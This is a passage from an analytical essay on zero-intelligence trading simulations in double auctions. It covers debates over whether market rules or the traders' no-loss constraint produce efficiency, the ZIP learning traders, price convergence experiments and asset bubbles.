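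The market can be efficient without clearing the book after every trade. LiCalzi and colleagues varied the probability of clearing it, and in the market with 200 traders average efficiency was above 90% whenever the probability was at least 0.7. With 1,000 traders, a probability of 0.2 was enough for 93% efficiency. Always clearing the book also had a practical drawback, since the market with 200 traders cancelled an average of about 18 orders for every trade.

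They also compared the profit that intramarginal traders received with the profit those traders would make at the equilibrium price, ignoring any profit above that amount. With 200 traders, intramarginal traders received 43.1% of their equilibrium profit without resampling and 70.9% with full resampling. The share peaked at 71.8% when the probability of clearing the book was 0.7.

These results weaken the claim that the double auction format alone makes up for traders' lack of intelligence. But the version without resampling is a harsh test. People in a real market can usually withdraw a bad order and submit a better one without waiting for the rules to cancel it. Random traders never decide to do this, so the rules have to replace their orders for them. LiCalzi and colleagues conclude that these traders need some resampling, but they don't rule out that well-designed rules can compensate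 for the traders' limitations.

### Price ceilings that shouldn't matter

In laboratory auctions in the early 1980s, a price ceiling set above the equilibrium price lowered early prices, which then rose towards equilibrium. In the textbook model, such a ceiling has no effect. The economist F. M. Scherer had predicted that sellers would use it as a focal point for collusion and keep prices near it.

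Gode and Sunder tested whether random traders would produce the same pattern. They used schedules from one of those experiments, with an equilibrium price of 46.5, and imposed a price ceiling of 47. The average price was 46.5 without the ceiling and 45.01 when the market rejected all bids and asks above it. The traders couldn't have changed their strategy in response to the ceiling, because their program didn't take it into account.

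In a market with one buyer who values a unit at 1 and one seller whose cost is 0, random bids and asks produce an average price of 0.5. If the market rejects orders above 0.8, trades can happen only at prices between 0 and 0.8, and the average price falls to 0.4, which shifts profit from the seller to the buyer.

With a second buyer, surplus can change too. Suppose one buyer values the seller's unit at 1 and the other at 0.4. Gode and Sunder found that efficiency was about 91% without a ceiling but only about 55.5% with a ceiling of 0.4, the lower end of the range of equilibrium prices. Only 40% of the bids from the buyer with a value of 1 were low enough for the market to accept, whereas all the bids from the other buyer were. The extramarginal buyer was therefore 2.5 times as likely to submit a valid bid, and could expect to win about five times in seven. On these odds, expected efficiency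 is:

(2 × 100% + 5 × 40%) / 7 ≈ 57%

Gode and Sunder then changed how the market enforced the ceiling. Instead of rejecting a bid above 0.4, the market lowered it to 0.4. Efficiency stayed at about 91%. Because the buyers, seller and ceiling were the same in both versions, this is probably the paper's clearest demonstration that a small rule can matter a great deal.

A ceiling can also raise efficiency by keeping out high-cost sellers. With one buyer who values a unit at 1 and two sellers with costs of 0 and 0.6, efficiency was again about 91% without a ceiling, and it approached 100% as the ceiling fell towards 0.6. But if extramarginal buyers are present, excluding the high-cost seller may leave a displaced buyer with nobody to trade with. Gode and Sunder couldn't establish in general which effect is larger. In the laboratory schedules, the ceiling barely affected efficiency. When each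 trader had one unit, it lowered efficiency by one or two percentage points if the market rejected bids above the ceiling, and not at all if the market reduced them to the ceiling.

The random traders reproduced five of the seven effects that economists had found with people. They couldn't reproduce the temporary jump in prices after a price ceiling was removed, because that depends on memory. They also couldn't reproduce persistent differences in bargaining ability, because every trader ran the same program. The human experiments also found that a ceiling had no effect once prices had settled at equilibrium. Gode and Sunder attribute this to experienced traders learning to adjust their behaviour to offset the change in the rules. If so, random traders are a better guide to the early stages of a market than to its later stages, after people have learned about it.

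### When the market makes mistakes

A market may also enforce its rules imperfectly. Sunder and Tan (2023), in *Institution vs. Behavior*, simulated a continuous double auction with random errors in three rules: the no-loss constraint, price priority, and the matching of bids with asks. They used 20 buyers and 20 sellers with one unit each, and ran each version 100 times. The errors were up to 10% in one version and up to 20% in another. With errors of up to 20% in the no-loss constraint, a buyer with a value of 500 might bid as much as 600.

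| Rules with errors | Efficiency, errors up to 10% | Efficiency, errors up to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| No-loss constraint | 94.2% | 85.4% |
| Price priority | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Matching | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| No-loss constraint and matching | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| All three | 90.9% | 73.5% |

Sunder and Tan describe the market as relatively robust to small errors, which is fair for errors of up to 10% in any one rule. At 20%, errors in the no-loss constraint alone reduced efficiency by more than 11 percentage points. They drew a new error each time a trader submitted an order, and a session allowed up to 10,000 orders, so an extramarginal trader had many chances to get an error in its favour. Matching errors could also cause losses. In one example, a buyer bids $50, a seller asks $55, and the market wrongly matches them at $52.50. If the good is worth only $51 to the buyer,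 the buyer loses $1.50 despite having bid less than the good was worth.

Errors in price priority had almost no effect, even though the 75% bound depends heavily on that rule. An error of up to 20% usually leaves a high bid ahead of a much lower one, and changes the ranking only when the two are fairly close. Sunder and Tan measured the effect of enforcing price priority with small errors, whereas the calculation with one unit and many buyers compares having the rule with not having it.

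## Is the ban on losing trades a market rule or a trait of the trader?

Gode and Sunder had to count the ban on losing trades as one of the auction's rules to give those rules so much credit for efficiency. Whether the ban is a market rule depends largely on what a market can enforce.

### The case for a market rule

A market only works if buyers pay and sellers deliver, so there is good reason to reject orders that a trader couldn't honour. Gjerstad and Shachat (2002), in *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments*, quote the passage in which Gode and Sunder put losing trades in this category. Gode and Sunder therefore called the ban a budget constraint, and other economists adopted the term. Larry Samuelson, for example, wrote in 2005 that a steady flow of offers, together with traders' budget constraints, pushes a market towards efficiency.

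The simulations can't show whether the ban on losing trades was a market rule or a trait of the traders. Sunder describes it as part of the traders' one-line program. The program could instead have drawn a buyer's bids from the whole range, 0 to 200, and left the market to reject any above the buyer's value. Either way, the valid bids of a buyer with a value of 90 would be spread evenly between 0 and 90. If the buyer drew again as soon as the market rejected a bid, the two versions would work identically. The dispute is therefore about which version better describes markets outside the laboratory.

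### Money and value

Gjerstad and Shachat accept that a market can enforce a budget constraint, but they deny that this is one. Let b be a buyer's bid, M the money the buyer has, and v the buyer's value for the unit. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A market can require b ≤ M, because a buyer who bids more than M may be unable to pay.
2. ZI-C buyers obey a different limit, b ≤ v. It follows from b ≤ M only if M ≤ v, meaning that no buyer has more money than the unit is worth to them.
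3. The market has no reason to require M ≤ v, and couldn't enforce it anyway, because it doesn't know v and usually doesn't know M.
4. The limit b ≤ v must therefore come from the buyer.

Suppose a buyer who values a good at 90 arrives with 200 and bids 120. The buyer can pay, the seller would gladly accept, and the organisers lose nothing. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that to prevent the trade, the organisers would have to ask the buyer's value, search for hidden money and confiscate the extra 110. Even then, the buyer could evade the rule by claiming a higher value.

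If the limit isn't a budget constraint, what is it? Gjerstad and Shachat identify it as individual rationality, which they define, following Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, as attempting only trades that leave one at least as well off as before. To show this, they write the buyer's utility as money plus the value of any units bought. (They add a constant that sets the payoff from not trading to zero, but it makes no difference here.) For a buyer who wants one unit, the two outcomes are:

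Utility without the trade = M

Utility after buying at price b = M − b + v

A buyer who has money M and pays b for a unit worth v is at least as well off after the trade if M − b + v ≥ M. This simplifies to b ≤ v, which is the ZI-C limit. M cancels out, so a buyer with 100 and a buyer with 10,000 face the same limit if the unit is worth 90 to both of them, whereas a budget constraint should depend on the budget.

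The seller's limit works the same way. A seller with cost c who sells at price a gains a − c, so the seller does not lose money if a ≥ c.

Buyers who want several units create another problem, because a budget doesn't limit what they bid for each one. A buyer with values of 90 and 70 would naturally have a budget of 160, the sum of the two. If the buyer could spend all of it on the first unit, they might bid 150 for something worth 90, as a ZI-U trader could. To rule out losses, the market needs a separate limit for each unit. Gjerstad and Shachat raise this as a difficulty in extending the model, because they believe each trader in the experiment wanted only one unit. If the traders had several units each, as they probably did, the original experiment has the same difficulty.

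On this reading, the gap between ZI-U and ZI-C traders measures the effect of trader behaviour.

Gjerstad and Shachat go too far when they conclude that individual rationality is "both necessary and sufficient" for a Pareto optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The comparison shows that ZI-C traders did better than ZI-U traders in one auction, which doesn't show that individual rationality is sufficient in every auction. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that individual rationality no longer suffices in a continuous double auction without resampling, where LiCalzi and colleagues' traders lost about half the surplus. The no-loss constraint may come from the traders, but its effect still depends on the rules.

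### An older theorem about random proposals

Gjerstad and Shachat also argue that economists shouldn't have found the 1993 result surprising, because a theorem from 1975 had already covered more general cases. Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter (1975), in *A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process*, devised a procedure that they called the B-process, with B standing for bidding. It runs in rounds:

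1. Each participant proposes a random trade, chosen from those that they could carry out and that would leave them no worse off.
2. If some of the proposals fit together, so that what some people give up is exactly what others receive, the trades take place. Otherwise nothing changes.
3. Everyone begins the next round with whatever they now hold.

Nobody ever accepts a loss, so no round can undo the gains from earlier ones. Under the theorem's conditions, whenever the allocation is not close to a Pareto optimum, the next round has at least a fixed positive probability p of bringing it close. The chance of t failures in a row is therefore at most (1 − p)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. Even if p is only 1%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is less than 1 in 20,000.

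The theorem requires an economy without externalities, meaning that trades don't affect people who aren't part of them. It allows indivisible goods and production in which larger quantities are cheaper per unit, both of which can be difficult for the standard theory of competitive markets to handle. When goods are divisible, the theorem also requires continuous preferences and a condition called openness. Openness means roughly that if an optimum is better than the current allocation, there is another feasible allocation close to that optimum that everyone prefers to the current one. Random proposals then have an area to hit instead of a single point.

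Hurwicz and colleagues show that the process can still fail if some goods are missing at the start. In their example, two people trade two goods, but neither has any of the second good. One person draws proposals at random from a two-dimensional area, and the only proposals that would help lie on a line within it. The probability of drawing a point on that line is zero, so they never reach the optimum, even though neither would refuse it.

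The theorem seems to support the view that efficiency comes from the traders. The B-process has no price priority and no public record of the best bid and ask, yet random proposals still lead to an optimum as long as traders never propose trades that would make themselves worse off. But the auction in the 1993 experiment differs from the B-process in two ways, both of which Gjerstad and Shachat acknowledged in 2002.

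One difference is that the B-process allows resale and Gode and Sunder's auction doesn't. In the earlier example of displacement, the $13 buyer gets the only unit and the $19 buyer gets nothing. In the B-process, the $13 buyer can then resell the unit to the $19 buyer, at $16 for instance, and eventually will.

The auction also limits every trade to one unit. Suppose a seller has two units that are worth 10 as a pair but only 2 if sold down to one, while a buyer values each unit at 6. Selling one unit would cost the seller 8 and gain the buyer only 6, so no price would suit both. Selling both units would cost the seller 10 and gain the buyer 12, so they could trade the pair at 11. The B-process allows this trade, but a single-unit auction can't reach it.

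These differences make it misleading to call the 1993 experiment a special case of the theorem, as Gjerstad and Shachat do. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the process takes. Gode and Sunder's traders captured nearly all the surplus without resale, which the theorem gives no reason to expect. Their success still depended on how well the auction's rules prevented displacement.

### Improving without maximising

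Tubaro agrees with Gjerstad and Shachat that the ban on losing trades isn't a budget constraint, and she suggests renaming it "trade-at-no-utility-loss". She traces the confusion to Becker, whose random shoppers chose from everything they could afford. Their income set the limit, regardless of their preferences. A ZI-C buyer's limit comes from the good's value to that buyer, so Gode and Sunder weren't really applying Becker's idea.

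Gjerstad and Shachat show that a buyer who maximises their utility function will have the demand schedule that the experimenter assigned. Tubaro objects that this assumes perfect rationality from the start, when the question is how rational the traders are. Her criticism of how they derive the demand schedule is fair, but it doesn't affect their main conclusion. To show that b ≤ v is individual rationality, they only need to compare the buyer's utility with and without one trade, which doesn't require the buyer to maximise anything.

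Tubaro's own model of the ZI-C trader is the consumer described by Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about tolls and public works in the 1840s. Dupuit's consumers never pay more than a good is worth to them, but they will accept any price below that, even when a much lower one would cover the producer's costs. They gain from the trade without trying to maximize their gain.

ZI-C traders are arguably less rational than Dupuit's consumer. Suppose a ZI-C buyer has a value of 90 and the best ask is 40. Dupuit's consumer would buy at once and gain 50. The ZI-C buyer bids at random between 0 and 90, so it has a 44% chance of bidding less than 40 and missing the trade on that attempt. Gjerstad and Shachat (2002) say that these traders do "seek profits", but the traders only avoid losses. Their profits arise when loss-avoiding orders meet in the auction. The claim that the traders sought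 nothing needs only a small correction, since they refused to trade at a loss but had no other aim.

Tubaro finds a further assumption about behaviour in the requirement that traders with several units trade the most profitable one first. John Duffy had pointed out that the rules of a double auction don't impose this order. Tubaro argues that a buyer who follows it must be able to rank their needs and act consistently on the ranking.

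She illustrates this with Dupuit's example of a household that buys 100 hectolitres of water:

| Use | Hectolitres | Value of each, in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal needs | 2 | 50 |
| Scrubbing the house | 2 | 20 |
| Watering the garden | 6 | 10 |
| Filling a pond | 10 | 5 |
| Running a fountain | 80 | 1 |

Water costs 1 franc per hectolitre. If a tax of 4 francs raises the price to 5, a sensible household turns off the fountain and buys 20 hectolitres. If the tax is 19 francs, the household buys only four, for personal needs and scrubbing. A household that kept the fountain running and gave up drinking water would be irrational, but the water company couldn't prevent it, because all the water comes through the same pipe. Outside the laboratory, only the household can make sure its most valuable uses come first.

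The ordering rule probably matters less than the no-loss constraint. Tubaro notes that Gode and Sunder also found high efficiency when each trader had only one unit, so there was no order to impose, although the rule did help in their later simulations.

### How close is it to a settlement rule?

Sunder's recent chapter contains an answer to Gjerstad and Shachat, though it doesn't mention them. He now calls the no-loss condition a form of individual rationality, as they do, but argues that it is "so weak as to be almost indistinguishable" from the budget or settlement constraints that markets impose. He also concludes that "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient" for efficiency, which is more cautious than the 1993 claim that profit motivation isn't necessary.

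Sunder is right that the condition demands very little, since a buyer only has to compare a price with a value. But only the trader knows that value, so only the trader can apply the condition. The condition is also easy to distinguish from a settlement rule when buyers have different amounts of cash.

Take the market from the price-priority calculation, with a seller whose unit costs nothing, one buyer who values it at 1 and another who values it at 0.5. Each buyer makes one random bid between 0 and some limit, and the seller accepts the higher bid. The result depends on what sets the limit:

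| Limit on bids | Limit for the buyer with value 1 | Limit for the buyer with value 0.5 | Chance that the higher-value buyer wins | Expected efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's value | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Cash, shared equally | 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Cash, with more for the lower-value buyer | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 62.5% |

In both rows with cash limits, nobody can bid more than they can pay, so every trade settles. When the buyers have equal cash, the auction does no better than drawing lots. When the buyer who wants the unit less has more cash, price priority makes the allocation worse than drawing lots would. A settlement rule has the same effect as the no-loss constraint only if each buyer's cash happens to match the buyer's value.

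Some experimenters have used a real settlement rule. Tubaro describes auctions that John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran in 1987, in which people could bid more than an item was worth to them. Each person began with a cash balance, and the experimenters added profits to it and subtracted losses. Anyone whose balance fell to zero could no longer bid. Under this rule, a buyer with a balance of 20 who pays 100 for a unit worth 90 loses 10 and stays in the market. The rule eventually removes people who keep losing money, but by then they may have taken units from buyers who valued them more.

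### Dealers and brokers

Gode and Sunder's reading works much better for a dealer who has no money and buys on credit. Suppose a customer outside the market has promised to pay the dealer 90 for a unit. The dealer can pay at most 90 for it, and a clearing house that has seen the customer's order can reject a bid of 91 because the dealer couldn't settle. In general, a dealer with money M and a guaranteed resale price R can pay up to M + R. When M is zero and R is the dealer's value for the unit, the settlement limit and the no-loss limit are the same.

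Laboratory buyers with no money of their own are in a similar position, because the experimenter pays them the assigned value for each unit they buy. This reading also helps explain the seller's limit. Gjerstad and Shachat argued in 2002 that settlement can't explain that limit, since a seller who already has the good can deliver it at any price. But in Sunder's account, sellers incurred the cost only when they sold. A seller with no money who must pay a supplier 80 can't settle after selling for 70.

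Even for dealers who start without money, though, the two limits differ after the first profitable trade. Suppose a dealer has one customer who will pay 90 and another who will pay 70. The dealer buys the first unit for 50 and makes a profit of 40. The dealer could then pay as much as 110 for the second unit and still settle every debt, whereas a ZI-C trader would bid no more than 70. A market rule that only required traders to settle their debts would therefore let the dealer spend the first profit on a losing trade.

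When a client trades through a broker, the client chooses the limit and the broker enforces it. If the client says to pay no more than 90, the broker's system can reject any higher bid, however much money is in the account. A person who sets a spending limit for a software agent divides the task in the same way. The broker can enforce the limit without knowing what the good is worth to the client. If it is worth only 60, the broker will still enforce the limit of 90, and the client may lose 30. An institution can therefore prevent traders from breaking a limit, but someone who knows what the good is worth still has to set that limit.

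### When the experimenter knows every value

In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses the values and costs, so a computer can check every order against them. The no-loss constraint can then be as much a market rule as the ban on bids above 200. Smith relied on his subjects to follow an instruction against losing trades, but a program can block losing orders. Tubaro accepts that Gode and Sunder had this power, but she describes them as acting like a perfectly informed central authority, which goes well beyond what a double auction requires.

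That authority is hard to reconcile with Sunder's own view of markets. In the same chapter, he criticises attempts to repair the theory of tâtonnement by assuming an all-knowing planner. He cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that information about what people want and can do is scattered among them, so an explanation of markets shouldn't depend on someone who has all of it. But an authority that enforced b ≤ v for every buyer and a ≥ c for every seller would need to know every value and every cost, and could then work out the efficient allocation without an auction.

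The third premise is therefore true of Gode and Sunder's laboratory but false of most markets that use a double auction. In those markets, the ban on losing trades comes from the traders or the people they trade for. For such markets, the 1993 experiment shows that a double auction can be highly efficient when its traders avoid losses, even if they do nothing else well.

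## Markets in which random traders stop matching human ones

In Gode and Sunder's double auctions, random traders achieved nearly full efficiency simply by avoiding losses. But Gode and Sunder tested only five sets of supply and demand schedules, in markets with a single good where traders had no reason to wait for a later period. Other researchers have since changed all of these conditions. Random traders often produced different prices from human traders, but they also captured noticeably less surplus in only some of the markets.

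### When every seller has the same cost

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) argued that ZI-C prices had averaged close to equilibrium because of the supply and demand schedules Gode and Sunder happened to use.

If one ZI-C buyer with value v and one ZI-C seller with cost c keep drawing new orders until the bid reaches the ask, the final ask is on average a third of the way from c to v, and the final bid two thirds of the way. The price is whichever of the two came first. If each is equally likely to come first, the average price is (c + v)/2. This calculation does not use the equilibrium price, which depends on everybody else in the market.

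In some markets, the average price among random traders still matches the equilibrium price. Suppose the price ceiling is 11 in the small market with values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Subtracting each value from 11 gives the list of costs, so every sequence of random orders has an equally likely mirror image in which a trade at 7 becomes a trade at 4. The average price therefore has to be 5.5, which is the middle of the equilibrium range.

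Now give all five sellers a cost of 5, which makes the supply curve flat. Only the buyers with values of 10, 8 and 6 can trade, and the equilibrium price is 5, because at any higher price there would be more willing sellers than buyers. But no ZI-C seller ever asks for less than 5, so prices can miss equilibrium only by being too high. On the halfway rule, the three buyers pay 7.50, 6.50 and 5.50 on average, for an overall average of 6.50. (The exact figure would be different in an auction where the best bid and ask stay on display, but it would still be above 5.)

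The allocation in this market is still perfect if the auction lasts long enough. The sellers are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which of them trade, and the buyers with values of 4 and 2 can't displace anyone because no seller will ask for so little. The surplus is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, the maximum. Only the prices are wrong in a market like this one, and Cliff and Bruten's abstract is about prices, although *Fools Rush In* (2019) describes Cliff's result as a failure to reach human levels of efficiency when supply is flat.

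Cliff (2008) explains the general case in a set of lecture slides, *Market-Based Systems*. ZI-C bids become less frequent as the price rises and asks become less frequent as it falls, so trades cluster where the two overlap. The average trade price is close to equilibrium if the overlap is symmetric around the equilibrium price, and otherwise differs from it by an amount that can be calculated in advance from the supply and demand schedules. Cliff and Bruten simulated markets with asymmetric schedules and found that ZI-C prices deviated from equilibrium in the way their analysis predicted. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), the study used fewer than 1,000 simulated sessions and no human traders.

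People have done better than ZI-C traders when the supply curve is flat. In the paid version of Smith's fourth test, prices fell to the sellers' cost by the third period, whereas ZI-C prices would still be above it after a thousand periods.

### A trader that learns its profit margin

Cliff and Bruten then looked for the smallest addition that would correct the prices. Their program, called ZIP for "zero intelligence plus", stores a profit margin and adjusts it in response to other traders' orders. A seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 40% asks for 70. A buyer with a value of 90 and a margin of 20% bids 72.

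Cliff's slides give the rules for changing the margin. In the table, q is the latest bid or ask in the market, and active traders are those who still have a unit to trade.

| Latest event | Who raises their margin | Who lowers their margin |
|---|---|---|
| A seller accepts a bid of q | Sellers asking q or less, buyers bidding q or more | Active sellers asking q or more |
| A buyer accepts an ask of q | Sellers asking q or less, buyers bidding q or more | Active buyers bidding q or less |
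| Nobody accepts an ask of q | Nobody | Active sellers asking q or more |
| Nobody accepts a bid of q | Nobody | Active buyers bidding q or less |

A seller that was going to ask for 70 and sees a trade at 80 could have asked for more, so it raises its margin. If it was going to ask for 90 and sees another seller accept a bid of 80, it has lost a customer, so it lowers its margin.

The size of the change comes from the Widrow-Hoff rule, a standard method in machine learning that moves a number part of the way towards a target. With p for the trader's current price, the steps are:

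1. Set a target price near q, with some random variation.
2. Calculate Δ = β × (target − p), where β is the learning rate.
3. Smooth the change by averaging it with the previous one: Γ = γ × (previous Γ) + (1 − γ) × Δ.
4. Move the price to p + Γ, and recalculate the margin from the new price.

Suppose the seller asking for 70 sees a trade at 80 and draws a target of 82. If β is 0.3, then Δ is 3.6. If γ is 0.5 and the previous change was zero, then Γ is 1.8. The seller's price rises to 71.80 and its margin from 40% to 43.6%.

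These rules should work well with a flat supply curve. In the small market with five sellers and only three buyers worth selling to, two sellers always miss out. They see trades below their own price and cut their margins, which brings the price down towards 5. It can't fall below 5 because the program doesn't allow a negative margin.

Cliff and Bruten report that ZIP prices were significantly closer to human data than ZI-C prices. They present ZIP as a "slight upward revision" of the intelligence that equilibrium requires, which seems about right. The program stores its own margin and its last adjustment, and it needs no information about other traders' values or costs. Its success doesn't show that people learn this way, since other simple rules might match the human data equally well.

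Price convergence doesn't guarantee efficiency either. *Minimal Intelligence Agents in Double Auction Markets with Speculators* describes simulations that mixed ZIP traders with speculators. Prices still converged to equilibrium, but efficiency fell as the number of speculators rose.

### Replacing every unit that trades

ZI-C prices did move towards equilibrium within each period of the 1993 experiment. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, wanted to know whether human prices converge for the same reason. One of their markets had these intramarginal units:

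| Trade | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Range of possible prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 140 | 30 | 110 |
| 2nd | 125 | 35 | 90 |
| 3rd | 110 | 40 | 70 |
| 4th | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| 5th | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 6th | 65 | 55 | 10 |

The next buyer has a value of 50 and the next seller a cost of 60, so trade stops. The equilibrium price is between 55 and 60. If trades happen in the order of the table, which economists call the Marshallian path, the first price can be anything from 30 to 140, but the last has to be between 55 and 65. The range of possible prices narrows because the traders with the most to gain trade first and leave, even if nobody learns anything.

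ZI-C traders roughly follow this path. At any moment, the remaining buyer with the highest value and the remaining seller with the lowest cost are the pair most likely to trade. Brewer and colleagues ran 1,000 ordinary periods with ZI-C traders and found a price variance of 531 across all trades but only 152 across the last trades of each period. The final prices averaged 52.6, slightly below the equilibrium range.

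There were 7,075 trades in those 1,000 periods, about one more per period than the equilibrium number of six. If the extra trade brings in the buyer with a value of 50 and the seller with a cost of 60, the surplus falls by only 10 from a maximum of 360, or less than 3%.

To remove the Marshallian path, Brewer and colleagues stopped traders' units from running out. They ran three experiments, each with 16 Caltech undergraduates, who saw two markets on their screens. In the public market, the students traded with each other under the usual double auction rules. In the private market, each student received offers from the experimenters, which replaced the traditional value and cost cards. A buyer who paid 70 in the public market could sell the unit to the experimenters for 110 if that was the private offer on the screen.

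As soon as a student used a private offer, or it had gone unused for two minutes, the computer gave it to the next buyer or seller. The students knew only that new offers could appear at any time. A buyer always had the value of 140 and a seller always had the cost of 30, so the range of possible prices never narrowed. The departure of the best-placed traders therefore couldn't explain any convergence in prices.

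Prices did settle down when humans traded. In the first 100 trades, the average price was 81.2 and the variance was 85.5. In the next six groups of 100 trades, the variances were 26.3, 21.5, 18.1, 22.3, 8.9 and 9.6, and in the last 93 trades the variance was 6.5. The experimenters then changed the schedules without telling anyone, raising the equilibrium range to between 180 and 185. Prices jumped around for a while and then moved towards the new range.

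ZI-C traders showed no such tendency. Brewer and colleagues simulated between 1.4 and 1.8 million trades for each of six sets of schedules, and the variance stayed constant, as it has to when every price is a fresh draw from an unchanging distribution. The table compares these simulations with the last group of human trades that the paper reports for each set of schedules, between 38 and 112 trades:

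| Equilibrium price range | Human average price | Human variance | ZI-C average price | ZI-C variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–60 | 63.4 | 6.5 | 78.3 | 675 |
| 180–185 | 164.7 | 40.4 | 176.8 | 486 |
| 55–60, with steeper demand | 75.9 | 8.7 | 95.0 | 1,657 |
| 180–185, with steeper supply | 172.5 | 77.7 | 169.6 | 964 |
| 80–85 | 102.9 | 24.8 | 118.2 | 1,650 |
| 205–210 | 197.4 | 5.7 | 193.5 | 1,017 |

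The variance is much lower for people than for ZI-C traders. For the first set of schedules, the standard deviations are about 2.5 and 26, respectively. However, none of the six human averages falls within the equilibrium range. In the second row, the ZI-C average is closer to that range than the human average, although the human average comes from only 49 trades.

Brewer and colleagues think the textbook range is the wrong benchmark for a market like this, because profitable units circulate faster. A buyer with a value of 200 uses it almost at once, and it passes to the next buyer, who does the same, while a value of 5 sits unused for two minutes. Over an hour, the value of 200 may therefore appear many more times. Counting every appearance gives a "velocity-adjusted" equilibrium, which fits the human prices better and explains why steeper demand raised them from 63.4 to 75.9 when the textbook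 range was the same. It also fits the ZI-C averages. For the first set of schedules, the adjusted equilibrium is 80 and the actual average was 78.3. But nobody can calculate this equilibrium until trading is over, so it describes the results more than it predicts them.

The experiment is strong evidence that people contribute something to price convergence that ZI-C traders lack, though it doesn't show what. It provides little evidence about efficiency, because Brewer and colleagues give no efficiency figures for these markets, and it isn't obvious what the maximum surplus would be when every trade makes another one possible.

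### Price variation in an ordinary auction

Gjerstad and Shachat compared prices under more normal conditions, with a fixed set of units in each period. They used the standard deviation of prices within a period and took the median over many periods:

| Traders | Periods used | Median standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ZI-C | 150 simulated periods | 8.53 |
| Humans | Periods 6 to 15 of five sessions | 1.70 |
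| Belief-learning program | All 15 periods of ten simulations | 1.74 |

The human figure leaves out the first five periods, when people were still learning. That makes the gap look larger than it would at the start of a session, but it's reasonable when comparing where prices settle, and ZI-C traders wouldn't have improved with practice anyway.

The belief-learning program comes from earlier work by Gjerstad and John Dickhaut. A seller estimates the chance that a buyer will accept each possible ask, based on which recent bids and asks led to trades, and picks the ask with the highest expected profit. Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 estimates a 90% chance of success for an ask of 60, 50% for 80 and 10% for 100. The expected profits are 9, 15 and 5, so it asks for 80. It doesn't consider how its ask will affect other traders' behaviour. The program's results, like ZIP's, suggest that human-like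 prices require some learning but not much sophistication.

Gjerstad and Shachat also object to calling the ZI-C price pattern convergence. They imagine a grain exchange where the first buyer of the day pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and the third $736, and so on until the last pays $514, which happens to be near equilibrium. The same thing happens the next day. Hardly anyone who traded there would say that the price had converged. The objection is persuasive for prices but does not affect the efficiency result, since Gjerstad and Shachat accept that ZI-C traders reach efficient allocations and dispute only why.

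### Prices that simple traders do reproduce

Some evidence on prices favours random traders. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, modelled a continuous double auction in which orders arrive at random, and compared it with data on 11 London Stock Exchange stocks. The model has one free parameter and predicts features of each stock's prices from the rates at which orders arrive. It explained 96% of the variation between stocks in the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76% of the variation in the rate of price diffusion, which measures how quickly a price wanders from its starting point.

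These figures are impressive for a model without strategy, and they come from a real market. But the model takes the flow of orders as given when it predicts how the spread differs between stocks, and people decided how many orders to send, for reasons that may be far from random. The study supports the idea that the mechanics of an auction shape prices. It can't show whether the exchange allocated shares efficiently, because measuring the surplus captured requires traders' values and costs, which nobody assigns to investors in London.

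Simple programs can also behave like people in asset bubbles. In laboratory experiments that began with Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams in 1988, people traded an asset that paid dividends for a fixed number of periods. If the expected dividend is 10 cents in each of 15 periods, the asset is worth $1.50 at the start and 10 cents just before the last payment. Yet when traders are inexperienced, the price often starts below this value, rises far above it as the value falls, and crashes near the end.

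A strict no-loss constraint based on dividends would rule out such a bubble, since no buyer could pay more than the remaining dividends were worth. Duffy and Unver (2006), in *Asset price bubbles and crashes with near-zero-intelligence traders*, therefore had to add some structure to the random traders' behaviour. Their simulated markets then produced bubbles and crashes comparable to those in the human markets and matched subtler features of the data.

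These markets are a weak test of efficiency. Miller (2002), in *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, notes that when dividends are certain, every allocation of the asset is equally efficient, because a share pays the same to whoever holds it. When dividends are uncertain, it would be better if the traders who mind risk least held the shares, but the experimenters don't know who those traders are. A bubble therefore moves money, perhaps a great deal of it, from some traders to others without a measurable loss of surplus.

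It's also unclear whether matching a bubble should count in the random traders' favour. According to Miller, people who have been through two bubbles rarely take part in a third, so the random traders resemble newcomers who may not yet understand the market. One explanation for human bubbles, from Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott, is that people in an experiment trade because they have nothing else to do, even when not trading would pay better, and random traders are likewise programmed to keep trading.

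### Trading two goods for each other

In the 1993 markets, a bad price only changed how a buyer and a seller divided their gains. In an economy where people trade two goods for each other, a bad price can also affect what they want next, because each trade changes what they hold. Brewer and colleagues note that this is an old worry in economic theory, and that Walras invented tâtonnement partly to avoid the problem.

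Suppose Anna has 8 apples and 2 pears, Ben has 2 apples and 8 pears, and each measures satisfaction by multiplying apples by pears. Both start at 16. An allocation is Pareto optimal in this economy if each person has equal numbers of apples and pears, and there are many such allocations that leave neither person worse off:

| Anna gives | Ben gives | Anna's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
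| 4 apples | 2 pears | 16 | 36 |
| 3 apples | 3 pears | 25 | 25 |
| 2 apples | 4 pears | 36 | 16 |

Only the trade of three apples for three pears is the competitive equilibrium, at a price of one apple per pear. The other two trades are also Pareto efficient, but the price of a pear is two apples in one and half an apple in the other. If Anna and Ben make random proposals and refuse any trade that would leave them worse off, they can end up at or near any of these allocations.

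The theorem of Hurwicz and colleagues applies here, but it doesn't establish which Pareto optimum random proposals will approach. So in a two-good economy, random traders may reach an efficient allocation and still be a poor guide to the price or to who ends up better off.

### When buying early is a mistake

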